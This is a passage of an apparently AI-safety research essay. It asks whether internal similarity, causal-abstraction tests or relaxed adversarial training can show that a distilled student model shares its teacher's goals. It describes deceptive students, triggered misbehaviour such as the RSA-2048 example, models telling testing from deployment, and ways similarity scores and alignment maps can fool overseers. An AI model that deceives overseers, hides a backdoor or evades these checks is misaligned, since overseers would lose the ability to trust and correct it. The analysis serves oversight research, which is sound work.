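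So a student can learn from a teacher's steps and still organise the calculation in its own way. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers changed the network's inputs, inspected its attention, and trained probes, but didn't swap the column sums inside it. The network could also contain the written totals in addition to the column sums they found.

### Whether the student uses its intermediate steps

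Some models reason in a short series of activation vectors before answering, feeding each vector back in as the next input. Coconut and CODI are two methods for training such models. CODI also trains some of the student's activations to match those of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. Researchers can change these vectors to test whether they affect the model's answer.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, swapped the intermediate steps between unrelated questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With written steps, a Llama 3 model's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. With Coconut's vectors, it hardly changed (60.9% to 61.0%). Three other models showed the same pattern. Swapping lowered their accuracy by 38 to 50 percentage points with written steps and by at most 3.4 with Coconut's vectors.

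Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are mostly placeholders. That is a reasonable reading of this test, though swapping them changed 17.9% of the Llama 3 model's answers. The models had also learned to use the vectors on logic puzzles, while many exam questions mainly require knowledge, so the vectors may have been of little use on them.

Latent vectors seem to matter more in arithmetic than in common-sense questions. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied Coconut and CODI models with six vectors each. They set one vector at a time to zero and counted how many answers changed. Several models changed 10–20% of their answers or more on school maths problems, depending on the vector, but mostly less than 10% on common-sense questions. Stronger models were less sensitive, perhaps because they had other ways to reach the answer. Setting a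 vector to zero is a crude test, since it can disrupt a network without showing what the vector represented.

The same study found that in models that wrote out their reasoning, changing a step mainly affected the next one. In Coconut and CODI models, the effect often skipped several steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early step to the last. CODI departed from the teacher's step-by-step order even though its training had rewarded it for matching the teacher's activations. This suggests that matching a teacher's steps may not reproduce how each step depends on the others.

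Some newer work no longer tries to match the teacher step by step. *LoRi* (2026) trains the student to match only the main directions in which the teacher's activations vary during its reasoning. This may well be a better way to pass on a skill. But if the teacher checks for harm only occasionally, that check might barely affect the main directions, and the student could fail to learn it. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) is more useful for safety because it tests both whether a student's vectors correspond to written steps and whether changing the vectors changes the answer.

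### Similarity over repeated rounds

Suppose a developer compares each student only with the previous model and gets a CKA score of 0.95 every time. Small differences can still add up over many rounds.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) explains how to keep track of them. For each model, make a table K of how similar its activations are for every pair of test inputs, after centring the activations. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle θ between two of these tables:

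CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖) = cos θ

where ⟨K, K′⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. This angle behaves like a distance, so the angle between the first model and the last can't be larger than the sum of the angles between neighbours. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses the same angle, and found that 1,000 test inputs were enough to estimate it reliably.

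A score of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18.2°. After four rounds the angles could add up to 72.8°, which has a cosine of about 0.30. After five rounds the total could exceed 90°, so the scores no longer guarantee any similarity.

This worst case can really occur. Suppose a layer holds two uncorrelated features, A and B, and each new model relies a little less on A and a little more on B:

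| Round | Variance of A | Variance of B | CKA with previous model | CKA with first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |

Every model looks very similar to the one before, but the last has nothing in common with the first.

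Even if each round scores 0.99, the scores no longer guarantee any overall similarity after twelve rounds. To guarantee an overall score of 0.95 after ten rounds, each round would need to score about 0.9995. This still wouldn't guarantee the same goals, because CKA can miss small but important differences.

The changes in real models may not all go in the same direction. If each round's change is unrelated to the earlier ones, the scores roughly multiply, which gives 0.81 after four rounds and 0.60 after ten. But we have reason to worry that the changes in iterated amplification do share a direction, since every round trains the model to become more capable.

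A developer can also compare each new model directly with the first one. In the table, this would reveal the change by the second or third round, without adding up angles. But the first model can't do the harder tasks that later models learn. On those tasks, we would expect even a benign successor to have very different activations, so we could learn little from a low score. The comparison is fairer on easier tasks, but those don't cover the new abilities.

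The original person is a better standard than the first model's activations. She helps produce the training answers in every round, and she can check each new model against her own answers to questions she can handle alone. In the 2018 experiments, training kept returning to easier questions as the tasks became harder, so the model X had a chance to correct earlier mistakes. For harder questions, she would have to rely on the inspections Hubinger proposes, which are only as reliable as the help she gets from the model she is checking.

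## What evidence would justify attributing the teacher's goals

Internal similarity to a benign teacher can be evidence about a student's goals, but it isn't proof. It should count for less the more often a student with different goals would look just as similar.

### How much a high score should change our minds

Bayes's rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds:

P(same | score) / P(different | score) = [P(same) / P(different)] × [P(score | same) / P(score | different)]

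"Same" means the student has its teacher's goals, and "different" means it doesn't. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how often the two kinds of student would get the score.

Suppose a developer is 80% confident that the goals match before measuring anything, so the odds are 4 to 1. The student gets a high score, which 90% of students with matching goals would get. If 80% of students with different goals would get it too, the likelihood ratio is only 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The odds rise to 4.5 to 1, and the developer's confidence rises to 82%. If only 1% of students with different goals would get the score, the ratio is 90, the odds rise to 360 to 1, and the developer can be 99.7% confident.

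| Students with different goals that get a high score | Confidence after a high score | Confidence after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 67% |
| 50% | 88% | 44% |
| 10% | 97% | 31% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 29% |

CKA probably belongs near the top of this table when the student starts from its teacher's weights, because the score is then high whatever the student's goals are. Subliminal learning gives us some reason to expect shared traits in that case, so it should raise the developer's confidence before the measurement, but it doesn't make the score more informative.

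Taking more measurements of the same kind doesn't help much either. If a developer gets a high score in each of 24 layers, multiplying the 24 likelihood ratios of 1.125 gives about 17, which would justify 98.5% confidence. But multiplying them is only valid if the scores are independent once we know whether the goals match. If all 24 are high because the two models started from the same weights, together they provide little more evidence than one high score.

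### Calibration on models with known goals

Researchers can't use ordinary students to measure how often a student with different goals gets a high similarity score, because nobody knows which of them have different goals. They would need model organisms, which are models deliberately given known goals. They could train many students with goals that differ from the teacher's and count how many score high.

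To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, they would need to test about 300 such students and see no high scores. With 20 students and no high scores, they could rule out only rates above about 14%. In the example above, a rate of 14% would leave the developer about 96% confident.

The students also have to be realistic. If they start from different weights or have different skills, almost any score will distinguish them from the teacher, and the rate will look too low. The hard cases are students with the teacher's starting weights, skills and ordinary behaviour, but a different goal. Suppose the measured rate is 1%, but one in ten real students with different goals is a hard case, and 80% of the hard cases get a high score. The real rate is then 8.9%, and the developer should be 97.6% confident instead of 99.7%, which makes the chance of being wrong nearly nine times as high as it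 seemed.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) carried out a calibration like this for algorithms. They designed six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. Sun and Toneva hard-coded each algorithm into a transformer, then generated 100 variants of that transformer with different architectures and weights. This gave them 600 networks with known algorithms, all at least 96% accurate.

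One test of whether two networks use the same algorithm starts by making a new version of each, altering only components that don't affect the task. It then checks whether each network is more similar to its own altered version or to the other network, so it doesn't need a fixed threshold for high similarity. If the networks use different algorithms, each should be more similar to its own altered version. If they use the same algorithm, either result should be equally likely. The score, called congruity, is 1 when the results are evenly split and 0 when the altered version is always more similar.

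Networks that used the same algorithm had high congruity, while pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01. The method also worked fairly well on language models that identify indirect objects. Earlier research had found that the GPT-2 and Pythia families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

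This is a much better test than a raw similarity score, but it would be hard to apply to goals. Researchers have to know which components matter for the task before they can alter the others. The four sorting algorithms were harder to separate, with an average congruity of 0.43 within that group. Two planners that differ only on whether the user should stay in control might be even harder to separate, especially because the underlying measure allows any linear map between the networks, including one that reverses a sign.

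The experiments on planted misalignment would be a good starting point for a calibration for goals. Askin and colleagues used aligned teachers and misaligned students that started from the same models, which are the hard cases a developer needs. But they measured the students' behavior, not how often the misaligned students would have passed a test based on a similarity score.

### Testing what a variable does

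Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. If it does, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

The earlier planner scores a plan as T + 3K, where K is 1 if the user stays in control. Researchers can compare a network with this algorithm through an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, the base and the source. They run the algorithm on the base input but replace K with its value from the source input. They then do the same in the network by copying the activations that supposedly represent K from the source run into the base run. The network passes if it chooses the same plan as the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which it passes.

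The activations that represent K may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations h into a new set of variables. If z is φ(h) for the base input, with the variables for K replaced by those from the source input, the network continues from

h′ = φ⁻¹(z)

A method called distributed alignment search finds the map by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible.

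To compare a student with its teacher, a developer could test both against the same algorithm, which predicts which way each choice should change.

Overall accuracy can still be misleading. If replacing K should change the chosen plan for only 5% of input pairs, an intervention that does nothing will be 95% accurate. This is likely to be a problem for goals, since the worrying alternatives to a benign goal lead to the same action nearly all the time. So the developer should report accuracy separately for the pairs where the choice should change.

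### A demanding standard

To attribute the teacher's goals to a student, I̶ would be reasonable to require all of the following:

1. Researchers have identified the mechanism that gives the teacher its goal.
2. Interchange interventions show that a mechanism in the student plays the same role.
3. The tests include inputs on which rival goals recommend different actions.
4. On those inputs, no other mechanism drives the student's actions.
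5. Researchers have calibrated the whole procedure on model organisms, including students with goals that differ from their teacher's.

The fourth requirement is needed because a student could copy the teacher's goal mechanism perfectly and also have another mechanism that takes over in rare situations. One way to look for this second mechanism is to hold the supposed goal variable, K, fixed while changing the input. If K is held at 1 but the student's choice still depends on whether a plan actually leaves the user in control, that information must be reaching the decision by another route.

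Separate experiments have met parts of this standard:

| Requirement | Partial success | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal mechanism in the teacher | Editing 11 channels in a maze-solving network often redirected it | The part that weighs the cheese against the corner |
| Same role in the student | Circuit distillation raised the rank correlation between the effects of patching teacher and student heads to 0.55 | A closer match, and a goal instead of object tracking |
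| Inputs that separate rival goals | Mini and colleagues moved the cheese away from the corner, and Marks and colleagues tested biases they had never rewarded | A list of rivals when nobody planted the goal |
| No other mechanism | Blocking 250 heads in a coding model sharply reduced its ability to follow instructions | Proof that no other heads matter, and a goal that doesn't come from the prompt |
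| Calibration | Sun and Toneva tested networks with six known algorithms | The same for goals |

These results come from very different systems, and none of the experiments meets the whole standard. The third requirement is the easiest to meet in a simple game, where researchers can invent a rival goal and build a level to test it. The fourth is probably the hardest, because it requires ruling out mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

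### One network with thousands of explanations

The standard assumes that researchers can identify the mechanism behind a behaviour, but there may be no single mechanism to identify. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

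They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 consistent ways. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for them in the network. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. A network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

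If a teacher has thousands of valid explanations, a student might match one but not another. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation only needs to be good enough to predict and control the network. For the safety argument, this seems right as long as the different explanations of a teacher predict the same choices. In the XOR network they do, because there are only four combinations of inputs and every explanation predicts the correct output for all four. But a language model will receive untested inputs, and explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different actions there. A developer therefore has to find inputs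 on which the remaining explanations disagree and test those.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason to leave a component out of an explanation, which is close to the fourth requirement. Some evidence suggests the problem is less severe in networks that do more. When they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates increased, up to about four. Language models do far more than four things, so their mechanisms may be better determined. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to large models, but think anyone who believes the problem disappears should have to show why.

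### Mappings that do the work themselves

Interchange interventions have a different weakness, which comes from the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, it can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. A perfect score would then not be evidence of how the network works.

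The proof needs a few technical assumptions, mainly that no layer loses any information about the input and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output. Because the activations still identify the input, a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's answer from them, then set the activations to values that make the network output that answer. The algorithm's reasoning is then carried out in the map rather than in the network.

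Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and an algorithm for identifying the indirect object in a sentence. Their non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

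One reply is to allow only linear maps, which assumes that language models store the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this assumption some support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. But small networks sometimes do, and nobody knows how a model would store a goal.

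Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, their previously successful map no longer worked well. A developer could also try to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights, or to a model organism that lacks the goal. If the map is just as accurate there, its accuracy on the student is not evidence that the student has the goal.

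Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes between inputs and one that changes the output, and make them look like a single causal variable. They found such false variables in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

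Here is how this could mislead a developer. Suppose one of a student's neurons is at 2 when a plan would take away the user's control and at −2 when it wouldn't, but no later part of the network uses this neuron. The student rejects a plan if a second neuron is above zero and accepts it otherwise. For two particular plans, the activations are:

| Plan | First neuron | Second neuron | Student's choice |
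|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user in control | −2 | −1 | Accept |
| Takes control away | 2 | −1 | Accept |
| First plan, after the intervention | 0 | 1 | Reject |

The intervention treats the sum of the two neurons as a single variable. It changes the first plan's sum from −3 to 1, to match the second plan's, and leaves the difference between the neurons unchanged. The student now rejects the first plan, so it seems to care about the user's control, even though it accepted the plan that really took control away.

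Researchers can catch this mistake by applying the third requirement, which includes running the student on the dangerous plan without any intervention. They can catch it only in situations they are able to create.

### A safe student need not resemble its teacher

A student might be safe even without internal similarity to its teacher. For example, Hubinger has proposed aiming for a system that returns whatever its own model of HCH, an imaginary tree of people consulting people, would return.

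In the discussion under his 2021 post *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger explains that a model that imitates HCH would not look like HCH inside "in the slightest". It would use its own methods of prediction and search, and its only objective would be to produce an output as close as possible to HCH's. He calls this kind of objective myopic. The model might reason about the distant future to predict HCH's answer, but bringing about a particular future would not be its objective. He argues that it would therefore have no incentive to deceive anyone.

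This student would differ from its teacher in both its internals and its goal. If Hubinger is right, a developer who insisted on high similarity could reject a safe student.

One commenter, arguing from what he took to be Yudkowsky's position, objected that a good enough imitation of HCH will deceive us in any situation where HCH would. An imitation too poor to reproduce the deception, he argued, will probably also be too poor to reproduce the long-term planning that makes HCH useful. Hubinger agreed that imitating something deceptive produces deception, and said the solution is to imitate something that isn't deceptive. Running HCH itself is not an option because it is far too inefficient. Hubinger also thinks HCH is probably not capable enough for the most important tasks, so a developer would eventually need a more powerful myopic objective.

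*Open Problems with Myopia* also notes that a model that sincerely tries to imitate people could still guess wrong about them. In the post's example, the model sees someone buy paperclips, concludes that people acquire them, and converts the universe into paperclips.

Myopia does not clearly rule out deception either. Suppose a model gains one point now by pressing a button but loses ten points in the next episode. A myopic model should press it. But if the model expects its earlier selves to reason exactly as it does, it may conclude that they pressed the button if and only if it does. Pressing would then mean a net loss of nine points, so the model refrains. Deceiving the developer would similarly require the model to give up something now for the sake of a different time. According to the post, any sequence of actions fits some myopic objective, so knowing that a model is myopic is never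 enough to establish that it is safe.

A developer who wanted Hubinger's kind of student would have to test for its aim directly. Interchange interventions might help with this too. If the student has that aim, its output should change to match when researchers change its internal prediction of HCH's answer, and stay the same when they change only its belief about whether it is still in training.

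### Inspecting the student directly

Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) develops Christiano's idea for checking a model without comparing it with a teacher. The aim is a model that always behaves acceptably, which is a lower bar than always behaving well because honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable.

Testing alone provides only a weak guarantee. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on n test inputs, its m inputs in use come from the same distribution, and before testing we consider every failure rate equally likely. Hubinger calculates that the probability of at least one unacceptable action in use is

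m / (m + n + 1)

After a million successful tests, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand uses but 99.9% over the next billion. The assumption about failure rates is deliberately cautious, but a deceptive model could fail more often than the formula predicts, because it might look for differences between testing and use.

In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, and training penalises the misbehaviour. But some inputs are impossible to produce in advance. For example, nobody had factorised the huge number RSA-2048 when Hubinger was writing. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors, no adversary can trigger the misbehaviour without finding them, though the model can easily check them if someone publishes them later.

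Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary *describe* such an input without producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer then estimates two probabilities. Their product is the penalty:

penalty = P(an input in use fits the description) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given such an input)

If the overseer puts the first probability at 1% and the second at 90%, the penalty is 0.009. Nobody can run the model on the input, so the overseer has to estimate the second probability by understanding how the model works.

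The proposal therefore depends almost entirely on transparency. Hubinger's list of what the overseer may need to know includes the model's knowledge of the world, the factors that most influence its decisions, what it would do in situations nobody can create, and the objective of any search it runs. An overseer who can't understand the model should remain uncertain and refuse to approve it. The hardest condition to meet is that training must be able to find a capable model that a properly sceptical overseer would approve.

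Training against the overseer's judgement could also produce a model that is good at hiding from the overseer. Hubinger hopes to avoid this by starting with a model that isn't deceptive and catching unacceptable changes early, so that training never reaches a model that can fool the overseer.

### When comparison saves work

The best argument for comparing a student with its teacher is that it might take much less work than all this. For example, Sun and Toneva used their method on Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters and found, as earlier research had, that both use the same algorithm to identify indirect objects. Researchers who want to understand that ability could therefore study only the smaller model.

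If fully inspecting one model takes 100 days and checking a student against an inspected teacher takes five, then inspecting a teacher and checking ten students against it would take 150 days, compared with 1,100 to inspect all eleven separately. The comparison could also be more reliable than a fresh search, because researchers would already know which variables to test and which way each should affect the student's choices.

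But the comparison can't replace the fourth requirement. Looking for the teacher's mechanisms in the student won't reveal a mechanism that the teacher never had, and such a mechanism is the main worry about a deceptive student. Some direct inspection of each student is therefore unavoidable, so the saving would be smaller than the example suggests. In iterated amplification, the teacher is partly a person, so there may be no complete inspection of the teacher to reuse.

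Comparing models can still help an overseer decide what to inspect. In one version of Hubinger's scheme, the overseer detects unacceptable behaviour in the current model and then searches earlier versions for the point where the behaviour began. With 1,000 saved versions, a binary search would inspect about ten. The developer would then retrain from just before the change. For this purpose, the differences between two versions are more useful than their overall similarity.
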